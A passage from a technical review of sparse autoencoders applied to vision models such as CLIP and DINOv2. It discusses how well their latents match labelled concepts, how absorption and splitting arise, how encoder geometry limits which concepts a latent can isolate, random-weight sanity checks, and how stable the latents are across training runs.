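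Delisle and Tan describe another problem, in language models, with judging importance from such edits. Their SAEs often rebuilt the dominant direction from dozens of latents that each pointed only partly along it, and whose other components cancelled out. Deleting one of these latents disrupted the cancellation and greatly increased the model's loss, even if the dominant direction stayed intact. On average, 47 of the 50 GPT-2 latents whose deletion did the most harm had no counterpart when they retrained the SAE from a different starting point. Delisle and Tan didn't delete latents in DINOv2, but its patch activations have the same kind of dominant direction. A large effect from deleting a latent there should count as evidence about the model only if the latent reappears in a second SAE.

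## Which concepts does a sparse code keep, split or drop?

To find out which concepts have their own latents, one needs a list of concepts that doesn't come from the SAE. Substitution tests and edits don't provide this information.

Klotz and colleagues took their list of concepts from two hand-labelled photo collections. CUB shows 200 species of bird, labelled for 312 attributes such as "cone-shaped bill" or "brown upperparts". COCO shows everyday scenes, labelled for 80 kinds of object. For each collection, they trained four types of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU) on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, at six dictionary sizes from 128 to 4,096 latents. They used linear probes on the dense embeddings as the upper bound.

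### Matching one latent, or several

Klotz and colleagues compare a latent with an attribute by recording only whether the latent is active on each image, not how strongly. Precision $P$ is the share of images on which the latent is active that also have the attribute, and recall $R$ is the share of images with the attribute on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$.

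Suppose that an attribute is present in images 1 to 4 of a set of eight:

| | Active on images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Latent B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Matching the attribute to a single latent picks A and gives a score of 0.67. This understates how well the SAE covers the attribute, because two latents each handle half of the cases. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match attributes to small groups of latents, and count a group as active if at least one of its latents is. Their procedure picks the best latent (A), removes the images it covers, and finds the latent that best fits the rest, here images 3 and 4. It keeps the new latent (B) only if adding it raises the group's F1 score. In the main experiments, the procedure stops at three latents.

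The crossing-off matters because the latents with the best individual scores tend to cover the same images, so the top few make a poor group. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 latents on COCO, groups of ten chosen by individual score reached 0.16, while groups chosen by the stepwise procedure reached 0.40 (both after subtracting a baseline for chance).

F1 can rank an uninformative latent as highly as an informative one. In the example, a latent that is active on all eight images carries no information about the attribute, but its precision of 0.5 and recall of 1 give it an F1 of 0.67, the same as A. Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing latents by $F_{0.5}$, a variant that weights precision more heavily than recall. A has an $F_{0.5}$ of 0.83, and the always-active latent has 0.56.

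A dictionary with thousands of latents will also contain some that match an attribute by chance. Matching scores for an SAE with random weights rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each result.

Some of the gap between groups and probes may come from the matching rule rather than the SAE. Klotz and colleagues motivate the groups with a striped belly, which an SAE might represent with one latent for stripes and another for the belly. But the rule joins latents by "or", so a group of these two would also accept a bird with striped wings or a plain belly. Joining by "or" only helps when each latent covers some of the cases of a concept. A probe can require both stripes and belly, for instance by giving each a weight of 1 and requiring a total above 1.5.

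### Changing one attribute at a time

A good match shows only that a latent and an attribute tend to occur together, so a latent for open water would probably match several attributes of ducks. To rule this out, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For example, an image generator changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted but left the bird's pose and background alone. For COCO, it removed one kind of object from the scene. After discarding failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of birds, covering 43 attributes, and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They checked all the scene pairs by eye, but only those bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind recheck, they rejected about 10% of the unflagged bird pairs, so the bird test contains some bad edits.

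TAPAScore measures whether the matched latents switch on and off when they should in these pairs. Suppose ten pairs change a bird's breast from solid to spotted. The group for "spotted" switches on in six pairs and off in one, an average change of +0.5. The group for "solid" switches off in four pairs, an average change of −0.4. The score is the change for the added attribute minus the change for the removed one, which is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9 out of a maximum of 2. For COCO, where the edits only remove things, the maximum is 1.

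Klotz and colleagues also counted how often an edit switched latents for attributes it was not meant to change. This happened for 12% of those attributes in the scenes and 21% in the birds. They consider these rates low, but about one in five unrelated bird attributes still seemed to change with each edit. Imperfect edits could explain part of that.

### Scores that an untrained SAE can pass

An interpretability measure should score a trained SAE higher than a random one. Klotz and colleagues tested their own scores and three older ones on trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and random activations. Their matching scores were clearly lower without training, and the score on edited pairs was almost zero.

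The older measures did worse:

- The MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. It hardly distinguished trained from random on either collection.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) trains a predictor to link latents with attributes. It failed on the birds but not on COCO.
- CKNNA measures whether images that are neighbours in the dense embedding are still neighbours in the sparse code. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones.

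The CKNNA result makes sense because an untrained encoder is roughly a random projection, and random projections preserve distances fairly well. A high CKNNA is therefore weak evidence about concepts, since an encoder can keep all the neighbours without isolating a single concept. The MS and FMS results call for some caution because these metrics are designed for individual latents, and Klotz and colleagues averaged them over the whole dictionary. The metrics may still be useful for ranking the latents of one SAE.

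### Better matches, weaker responses

Using more latents per attribute does little to close the gap between the SAEs and the probes on the bird attributes. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per attribute in a TopK SAE, half of the attributes needed no more than five, and the average score levelled off after about three. A matching method that chooses latents by how strongly they are active was competitive on COCO with small dictionaries, but barely better than chance on the birds.

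A second set of probes, trained on the complete sparse codes, would show how much of the gap is lost information by separating the attributes that the SAE dropped from those it scattered over many latents.

Scores on COCO were clearly higher. Its 80 objects are easier to tell apart than 312 details of bird plumage and anatomy, many of which differ only in the body part they describe.

One might expect a larger dictionary to do better, because it has room for more concepts. For CLIP embeddings of birds, it depended on the type of SAE:

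| SAE type | Match with annotations | Response to edited images |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 latents, then drops | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Follows the match closely |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Follows the match closely |
| JumpReLU | Rises from 256 to 4,096 | Roughly stable |

The TopK row is the most troubling because the annotations alone would favour a large dictionary, whose latents respond worse when the attribute actually changes. COCO showed a similar split. Matches improved up to about 512 or 1,024 latents and then levelled off, while the response to edits got worse beyond that size for TopK and BatchTopK. JumpReLU's response got worse only at 4,096 latents, and Matryoshka's was best at 2,048, though its scores were lower overall. Across all the COCO SAEs, a better match by groups of latents did not predict a better response to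 edits.

Splitting probably explains some of this decline. If a large dictionary has a dozen latents for different kinds of spotted breast, a group of three misses most of them, and the edited bird may activate one of the others. A shortage of data may also contribute to the decline on birds, since the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed new bird images worse as they grew, which suggests overfitting. With DINOv2, the decline was milder, and the Matryoshka SAE for birds responded best at the largest sizes. Large dictionaries thus tend to do worse, but this depends on the vision model. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes as the best compromise.

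Klotz and colleagues found a similar optimum for the number of active latents. With a dictionary of 1,024, the match was best at 16 or 32 active latents on birds and got much worse above that. By contrast, the Prisma SAEs needed around 500 active latents per patch to reconstruct CLIP well. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Klotz and colleagues recoded only the class token at the last layer, but they suggest that the settings that best preserve behaviour differ from those that best isolate concepts.

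### Rare concepts and concepts with a location

Klotz and colleagues report averages over all attributes and illustrate them with a few examples, so readers can only guess from those examples which kinds of concept SAEs tend to miss.

A sparse code captures common, visually distinctive concepts well. For "giraffe", the four most strongly activating images all showed giraffes, with both small and large dictionaries and with both single latents and groups. The same was true of cone-shaped bills and brown upperparts in the bird photographs. The results were less clean for "horse", where the top images with 2,048 latents included one of a bench and one of a dog.

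The SAE failed on purple underparts, which appeared in none of the four top images. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to rarity, which is plausible given the training objective. Suppose a concept adds a component of length one to the embedding of every image that shows it. Leaving it out adds a squared error of 1 on each of those images. Averaged over the training set, that is 0.1 if 10% of the images show the concept, but only 0.001 if 0.1% do, in which case almost any other use of the latent would reduce the error more. A probe doesn't have this problem because each attribute has its own objective.

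*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how unevenly SAEs use their latents. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents for models such as CLIP, 512 latents accounted for 99% of the total activation. The other 3,500 or so are rarely used, and they also change most from one training run to the next. If a rare concept gets a latent, it is likely to be one of these.

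For "orange upperparts", the top four birds were all orange, but three were orange underneath. The latents had captured the colour but not its place on the body. CLIP's class token may not encode the place clearly, the SAE may have dropped it, or the "or" rule may have been unable to combine "orange" with "upper". Telling which explanation is right would require the probe's score for this attribute.

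Some apparent failures are labeling errors. The latents for "striped breast" activated on birds with striped breasts, including one that was plainly mislabeled. The probes were trained on the same labels, so these errors limit them too.

### Splitting, absorption and merging

A concept can be present in the code but hard to find because the SAE divides images differently than people would. This can happen in three ways.

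*Splitting* replaces one concept with several narrower ones. Instead of one latent for dogs, the dictionary has separate latents for terriers, hounds and dogs in snow. No single latent has high recall for "dog", but together they cover it, and matching the concept to a group of latents can find them.

In *absorption*, a general latent remains but fails to activate on some examples of its concept. A bird latent might activate on every kind of bird except flamingos, because the flamingo latent also encodes "bird". Researchers first documented this in language models, where a latent for words beginning with S failed to activate on a few such words that had more specific latents. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the bird latent's top images are all birds, and the flamingos can be found only by checking images that don't activate it.

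The training objective actually rewards absorption. Let $p$ be the direction for "bird" and $c$ the direction for "flamingo", both of length one and perpendicular. An ordinary bird has the embedding $p$. A flamingo, which is always also a bird, has $p + c$. Now compare two dictionaries:

- With one latent for $p$ and one for $c$, a flamingo activates both at strength 1. The L1 penalty counts a total activation of 2.
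- With a latent for $p$ that stays silent on flamingos, and a flamingo latent with the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, a flamingo activates only the flamingo latent, at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

Both reconstruct every image perfectly, but the dictionary with the hole is cheaper. Training can also get there gradually. If the flamingo latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the bird direction, the total activation for a flamingo is

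$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. It falls all the way, and the reconstruction error never rises to stop it. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its $K$ places, which it can use to reduce the error elsewhere.

Matryoshka SAEs should suffer less from absorption. If the bird latent belongs to the small first group and the flamingo latent doesn't, the first group has to reconstruct flamingos without the flamingo latent, so a bird latent that fails to fire on them causes a reconstruction error. In the tests by Klotz and colleagues, however, Matryoshka SAEs had no general advantage, and on COCO with CLIP they responded more weakly to edits than the other types did. The tests didn't measure absorption separately, so it isn't known how common it is in vision SAEs.

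*Merging* combines concepts that usually occur together, such as skis and snow. Suppose again that each has its own perpendicular direction of length one. A single latent halfway between the two reconstructs a ski slope perfectly. On a snowy street without skis, it reconstructs both snow and skis at half strength, which gives a squared error of 0.5. If only 2% of snowy images lack skis, the average error on snowy images is 0.01, and the SAE uses one latent instead of two on the other 98%. Merging may explain the "sports ball" latent that was really about tennis.

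When latents are scarce, the objective favors merging concepts, such as skis and snow, into one latent. As the dictionary grows, it increasingly favors splitting them, with separate latents for powder, slush and ice. No dictionary size can be expected to suit every concept, because the right amount of detail depends on what people want to know, which the objective doesn't include.

### What shape a latent can have

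Some concepts are hard for an SAE to isolate, however often they occur, because of how its encoder works. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that a latent can stand for a single concept only if the region of embedding space where the latent is active has the same shape as the concept's region.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active where a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers exceeds a threshold, which means everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore isolate a concept only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary separates it from everything else. For example, a model might store the brightness of an object along one line, with dark objects at 1, grey ones at 2 and white ones at 3. A latent active above 2.5 picks out white and one active below 1.5 picks out dark, but no single threshold picks out grey, because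 it lies between the other two.

TopK latents compete, so the region where one is active depends on the others' activations. Hindupur and colleagues show that these regions are made up of pyramids with their tips at the origin. These regions can separate concepts that lie in different directions, but they do poorly with concepts that differ mainly in distance from the origin, like the three shades here.

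In a test with artificial two-dimensional clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU found a latent with an F1 of 1 for a linearly separable cluster, but never got above 0.5 for one that wasn't linearly separable. TopK was mediocre on both.

TopK also struggles when concepts need different numbers of dimensions. Whether a photograph is in colour might take one number to describe, while an animal's posture takes many. Hindupur and colleagues created five clusters that vary in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when $K$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. Since $K$ is the same for every input, a value that suits the simplest cluster is too small for the others. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted better by using more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

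Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE without these restrictions, called SpaDE. Each of its latents has a prototype, a point $w_i$ in embedding space, and the code depends on the distance from the embedding to the prototypes:

$$z = \text{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda \lVert x - w_i \rVert^2\big)_{i=1,\dots,s}.$$

The sparsemax function sets the latents with distant prototypes to zero and makes the others add up to 1. A SpaDE latent can therefore be active in a limited region around its prototype, such as the one for grey. SpaDE scored a perfect F1 on both artificial clusters.

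They then trained all four types, with 200 latents each, on DINOv2 embeddings of ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's latents matched single classes best, with a perfect F1 for four of them: tench (a fish), English springer, French horn and gas pump. The scores of ReLU and JumpReLU varied from class to class, which suggests that some classes are more linearly separable than others. So the encoder's shape makes a difference on a real vision model. But ten mutually exclusive classes are an easy test, and one that suits prototypes well. Most photographs contain many concepts at once, and Hindupur and colleagues leave open how the encoders would handle them. They also warn that SpaDE can split concepts too finely.

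### Colours, positions and other continuous concepts

Hue, size, position and viewing angle vary continuously. If a model represents them faithfully, similar values have similar embeddings, and the embeddings for all the values form a curve or surface (a manifold). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how an SAE represents such a manifold.

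Suppose a model arranges hues on a circle of radius one. An SAE can represent this circle in two ways. Four latents that point in both directions along the two axes of the circle's plane reconstruct every hue exactly, with at most two active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*, because one small group accounts for the whole shape. The alternative is *tiling*, in which each latent covers a stretch of the circle. With twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart and only the nearest one active, every hue is within 15 degrees of its latent. The average squared error is about 2.3%, so R² is 0.977.

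Tiling suits an SAE because it needs only one active latent per colour. The result is twelve separate latents, including one for orange and one for yellow, and nothing in the code shows that orange lies between red and yellow. The reconstruction still contains the colour circle, although no single latent represents it.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial data made by mixing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on this data. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, they broke the shapes into pieces and used the same latents for unrelated shapes. With more, they described each point with many redundant latents, which the researchers call *dilution*.

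Their evidence from a real model comes from language, not images. In Llama-3.1-8B they found curved shapes for days of the week, years, temperatures and colour words, and trained five types of SAE on the same layer. All five types needed many more latents to reconstruct a shape than the shape has dimensions. To represent years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. The two together identify the year, but there is no latent for "around 1950".

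The pieces are also hard to reassemble because latents for neighbouring stretches of a shape needn't have similar directions. Comparing directions therefore didn't reveal which latents belong together. Statistics on which latents are active together, or never active together, worked better. Bhalla and colleagues used them to recover the shapes for temperature and colour, and found one they hadn't looked for, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They describe the method as a workaround limited by how well the latents tile the shape.

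The same experiment on a vision model would show how far this applies to images. The DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues gives some reason to think it does. Three of its 32,000 latents were active across the whole dataset, and they indicated whether a patch lay towards the left, the right or the bottom of the image. Position is continuous and every patch has one, so it fits badly into a code in which each latent is supposed to be active only rarely. In the last layers of DINOv2, information about position shrinks to a flat, two-dimensional sheet.

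Fel and colleagues also found pairs of latents with almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. An SAE latent can't be negative, so a single axis from white to black takes two latents. Counting latents therefore gives two concepts where the dense model may have one scale.

To test their suggestion that concepts are regions around typical examples, Fel and colleagues used archetypal analysis, which rebuilds every embedding as a weighted average of a few extreme cases. With ten such cases per image, it reconstructed patches at least as well as the SAE. Archetypal analysis had an advantage in this comparison because it can use new cases for every image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say other geometries could produce the same results. If their suggestion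 is right, the activations of a single layer wouldn't determine what the concepts are, because, as they prove, such mixtures can generally be decomposed in more than one way.

### Concepts without a word

The DINOv2 dictionary also contains concepts that people would be unlikely to think of labelling. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important latents was active on nearly every patch except those showing the animal. This latent stopped being active when Fel and colleagues masked the animal, so it doesn't simply detect background. For the rabbit class, it means roughly "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here". A heat map of the latent would make the classifier appear to rely on the background, such as grass.

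Hundreds of other latents were active only on DINOv2's register tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the image. They responded to properties of the whole image, such as motion blur, lighting or wide-angle lens distortion. An SAE trained on patches alone would have missed them.

A learned dictionary can include concepts that have no name, because it doesn't depend on language, but somebody then has to work out what each latent means. SpLiCE, a method for CLIP, instead uses a fixed list of words as its dictionary. Each word is represented by the vector that CLIP's text network gives it, and SpLiCE describes an image as a sparse combination of these vectors. Every entry has a name from the start, but a concept without a word on the list can't have an entry. An unfamiliar pattern on a microscope slide might come out as "lace" plus "coral", or not at all, because the list has no word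 for it, even if CLIP represents it well.

Describing images with words also relies on CLIP representing a thing and its name in much the same way. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on image and text embeddings together, for CLIP and three similar models. Nearly all of the heavily used latents were active almost only for images or almost only for text. At first sight, the models seem to have separate concepts for images and text, although their training is meant to bring images and captions together.

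Much of this separation comes from the SAE, however. Many of the latents had directions that barely distinguish images from text. The SAE sets all but the largest latents to zero, which turns a small difference in the dense model into a nearly complete division in the sparse code. Suppose that texts score one standard deviation higher than images on average along a certain direction, and that both follow a bell curve. Using this direction to classify inputs as text or image would give the right answer at most 69% of the time. But if the latent becomes active only at two standard deviations above the average text, 2.3% of texts activate it and only 0.13% of images do. With equal numbers of both, about 17 out of 18 activations come from text.

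To find the latents that belong together across this division, Papadimitriou and colleagues compute a "bridge score" for every pair:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\big[z_{\text{image}}^{\top}\, z_{\text{text}}\big] \odot \big(D D^{\top}\big).$$

The first factor is large if one latent tends to be active for an image when the other is active for its caption. The second is the similarity of their directions, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. Many latents had such partners, often several on each side. A shared concept such as "red bus" can thus appear in the code as a cluster of image latents linked to a cluster of text latents. An image and its caption have almost no latents in common, so counting only shared latents would underestimate how much the dense model connects the two.

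## Are the features that a sparse code adds real, and can people read them?

An SAE with ten times as many latents as the dense model has units offers ten times as many candidates for a readable feature. The extra candidates are a gain only if they correspond to something in the model and people can tell what they respond to. The researcher chooses the number of latents before training, so that number is not evidence of either.

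### Latents and dense units on one scale

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) argue from numerical scores that SAE latents are more monosemantic than CLIP's own units. They trained SAEs on the class token of a large CLIP model and scored both the latents and CLIP's units with the MonoSemanticity score (MS). The score assumes that a unit with a single meaning should respond to images that resemble each other.

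To score unit $k$, they first rescale its activations over a large set of images to run from 0 to 1, which gives a value $\tilde a_n$ for image $n$. Each pair of images gets the weight $r_{nm} = \tilde a_n \tilde a_m$, which is high only if both images activate the unit strongly. A second vision model, usually DINOv2, embeds the images, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The score is the weighted average similarity:

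$$\text{MS}^k = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} r_{nm}\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} r_{nm}}.$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, $N(N-1)$, instead of the total weight. Some reported scores reach 1.00, which under this formula would require every image to activate the unit fully and look the same. The scores only make sense as a weighted average, which is how the paper's text describes them.

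On this scale, the latents score much higher than the dense units. The best dense unit in CLIP's last layer scored 0.01. In SAEs with as many latents as the layer has units, the best latent scored 0.57 with BatchTopK and 0.82 with Matryoshka, so a larger dictionary can't explain the difference. About 90% of the Matryoshka latents scored higher than the dense units. With 64 times as many latents as units, the best score was 1.00.

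The typical latent scores much lower than the best one. Average scores were between 0.12 and 0.23 for the last layer, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for layer 11 of the same model. Large dictionaries also contained latents with scores as low as −0.12, lower than any dense unit. Forcing more sparsity raised the average score but made reconstruction worse. With one active latent per image, the average MS was 0.37 and R² was only 31%, while 50 active latents gave 0.07 and 75%.

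The comparison is also somewhat unfair to dense units. Suppose a set of four images contains two of parrots, one of a phone and one of a ruler. The two parrot images have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has a similarity of 0. A latent with activations of 1, 0.9, 0 and 0 scores 0.8, because only the parrot pair has any weight. A dense unit with rescaled activations of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0 responds most strongly to the same two parrots but scores only 0.35, because the phone adds two more pairs with considerable weight. Across tens of thousands of images, far more activate a dense unit moderately than strongly, which pulls its score towards the average similarity of any two images.

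The results fit this pattern. With DINOv2 as the judge, dense units in the last layer had a mean MS of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0002. With CLIP as the judge, they all scored between 0.47 and 0.50. MS hardly distinguishes one dense unit from another, so the gap between units and latents partly reflects density itself. That is partly fair, because a unit that is half active on every image gives little information about any one of them. But the gap doesn't show that a dense unit's top images are unrelated.

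A study with people avoids the problem because it used only top images. Pach and colleagues showed 71 people a total of 1,000 pairs of image grids, each grid holding the 16 images that most strongly activate one unit or latent. For each pair, three people chose the grid whose images looked more similar and more focused on one thing. The majority choice matched the grid with the higher MS about 80% of the time. Agreement was 56%, close to chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 93% when they differed by more than 0.8. So a large difference in MS corresponds to a difference that people see.

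There is also some evidence that changing a latent changes a model's output. LLaVA is a language model that receives images through CLIP's vision network. When Pach and colleagues gave it a blank white image, asked for a love poem and raised a latent for pencils, the poem became one about pencils. In a broader test, they fixed one latent at a time at a high value and asked LLaVA to describe the image in one word. With the white image, the similarity between that word and the images that most activate the latent rose from 0.21 to 0.26. For comparison, random pairs of an image and a class name average 0.19, and correct pairs average 0.28.

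### What a partly random dictionary achieves

Coherent images and successful steering would be good evidence for real features if an SAE without real features couldn't produce them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with one part held at or near random values:

- In the *frozen decoder*, every latent keeps a random direction, and training adjusts only the encoder and the offsets.
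- In the *frozen encoder*, random patterns determine what activates each latent, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

All the scored comparisons on real activations used language models. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

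| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Recognising a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on an automatic test of readability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. A researcher could publish the soft-frozen SAE as a success based on these scores.

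How damaging this is depends on the baseline. The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still acquire a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, and training can raise this to roughly 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, but a latent can become much more similar to a feature without reaching it. The frozen decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn what activates each latent, which is all the readability test measures.

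The frozen encoder is the hardest test, and the fully trained SAE clearly beats it. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 for readability. It scored 0.64 on the concept test, where guessing gives 0.5, so it kept well over half of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. Across all layers and models, full training gave significantly better explained variance in 30 of 30 comparisons, better concept recognition in 21 and better editing in 20. Training therefore helps, but a partly random dictionary can mostly reach the scores that people usually quote as proof of real features.

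There is little evidence from images. Korznikov and colleagues took the Prisma SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP, made copies with random weights, and compared by eye the images that activate rarely used latents in each, without scoring them. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. None of the frozen baselines was run on a vision model. The untrained SAE of Klotz and colleagues did much worse than trained ones on images, but an untrained SAE is easier to beat than one with half its parts trained.

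### One set of activations, many dictionaries

Artificial data allows a stricter test because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues made vectors of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, explained variance was still 71%, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

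This was a severe test because, by the compressed-sensing estimate $K \log(N/K)$, a code with 20 of 3,200 features active needs a vector of about 100 numbers, which put the data at the edge of what is recoverable. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave the SAEs more room, with vectors of 768 numbers and 60 active features. With 3,072 equally common features, the directions found by ReLU and TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.98 with the true ones. With 12,288 features, this fell to 0.37 for ReLU and 0.18 for TopK, where random directions would score about 0.15. SAEs can thus recover the true features almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on how many there are and how unevenly they occur. Nobody knows the number of features or how unevenly they occur for CLIP or DINOv2.

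With a real model, researchers can at least check whether two SAEs agree with each other. They train both on the same activations with the same settings and change only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, pair up the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. For dictionaries with $c$ directions of length one, $d_i$ and $d'_i$, stability is the average similarity of the pairs:

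$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ runs over all possible pairings. TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 scored only about 0.5. In one comparison, the second most important latent for the class "rabbit" had no closer match in the other run than a direction with a similarity of 0.58. Changing 5 or 10% of the training data had a similar effect to changing the seed.

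Fel and colleagues take an average similarity of 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts return and half are new. The average can't show this, since every latent might equally have a match with a similarity of 0.5. Choi and colleagues report the distribution for individual latents, which is more informative. Of the 12,288 latents in a ReLU SAE for CLIP, about 4,000 had matches in two other runs with an average similarity above 0.7, and the rest had weaker matches.

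Different seeds produce different dictionaries because the training objective has many nearly equivalent solutions. Training starts from random directions and improves them step by step, so it ends at a good solution near where it started. The direction of a seldom active latent has little effect on the objective, which would explain why Papadimitriou and colleagues found that rarely used latents changed most.

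Choi and colleagues suspect that the encoder makes the problem worse. It has to find the code for an image in one pass, and training then adjusts the dictionary to fit that imperfect code. To measure how imperfect the codes were, they kept the dictionary of a trained ReLU SAE and searched for the best code for each artificial input separately. With 3,072 features, the correlation between recovered and true activations rose from 0.83 to 0.98, and R² from 0.66 to 0.89. With 12,288 features, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. A better search for codes helps little once the dictionary is wrong, so the search has to be improved during training.

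### Two ways to make the runs agree

The Archetypal SAE restricts where a latent's direction can point. Each direction must be a weighted average of actual activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

$$d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\, a_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij} = 1.$$

An ordinary SAE can place a direction anywhere in the embedding space, including where no image lies. If each direction must be an average of real activations, it stays within the region the data occupy (their convex hull), which is the same for every seed. According to Fel and colleagues, this constraint makes SAEs about as stable as older dictionary learning methods, which are more reproducible than ordinary SAEs but reconstruct worse. A relaxed version lets directions leave the region slightly and reconstructs as well as the best ordinary SAEs.

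ConSDL, the method of Choi and colleagues, removes the encoder. For every input, an iterative algorithm searches for the non-negative code that best balances reconstruction error against an L1 penalty. A second step keeps the chosen latents but recalculates their strengths without the penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. Training then updates the dictionary, with an extra penalty on latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

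They tested ConSDL on CLIP, DINOv2 and two small language models, with three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity, for 36 configurations in all. They measured how similar the paired directions are and how strongly the activations of paired latents correlate over the same inputs. The second measure matters because two latents can point the same way and still respond to different images.

| | ConSDL | Gain over the average of six SAE types | Gain over the best of the six |
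|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of directions | 0.84 | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Correlation of activations | 0.78 | 35.9% | 13.3% |

The direction score is thus hardly better than that of the best existing type, an SAE based on matching pursuit. The main improvement is in the activations, which agree much more from run to run than that SAE's do. The six types don't include the Archetypal SAE, so these results don't show which of the two remedies works better.

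The gain is clearer for individual latents. In the largest CLIP dictionary, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 latents had matches above 0.7, more than twice as many as in the ReLU SAE. Groups of similar latents also had nearly the same relative sizes in every run, with a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.22 for a Matryoshka SAE.

Agreement between runs did not make the latents much better at isolating known concepts. Choi and colleagues trained classifiers on the one or five most informative latents for each class in six image collections. With one latent, ConSDL scored highest on CLIP, at 0.52 against 0.49 for the runner-up. With five latents on DINOv2, it scored 0.50, below the best SAE's 0.54. ConSDL also takes more computation, because it solves an optimisation problem for every input.

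### Does an unstable latent have to be false?

It is reasonable to expect features to be reproducible, since a feature of CLIP shouldn't depend on the random seed used in training, but two different dictionaries can both be right. For example, four latents along two perpendicular axes can reconstruct the colour circle exactly. Rotating all four by 45 degrees gives new latents that reconstruct it equally well, with the same average sparsity, yet each has a similarity of only 0.71 with its counterpart in the old set. The colour circle is a property of the model, but the choice of axes comes from the SAE.

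Dictionaries can also differ in how finely they divide a concept. One ReLU latent for CLIP responded broadly to beer-related objects, and Choi and colleagues found five ConSDL latents with similar directions that responded to details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. The five had a similarity of about 0.5 with each other, which gives each a similarity of about 0.77 with their average, so the broad latent may be little more than that average. A one-to-one pairing matches the broad latent with one of the five and leaves the other four without a proper partner, although both dictionaries describe the same thing. The same happened between two ConSDL dictionaries of different sizes, where one latent for golden retrievers corresponded to six for details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies.

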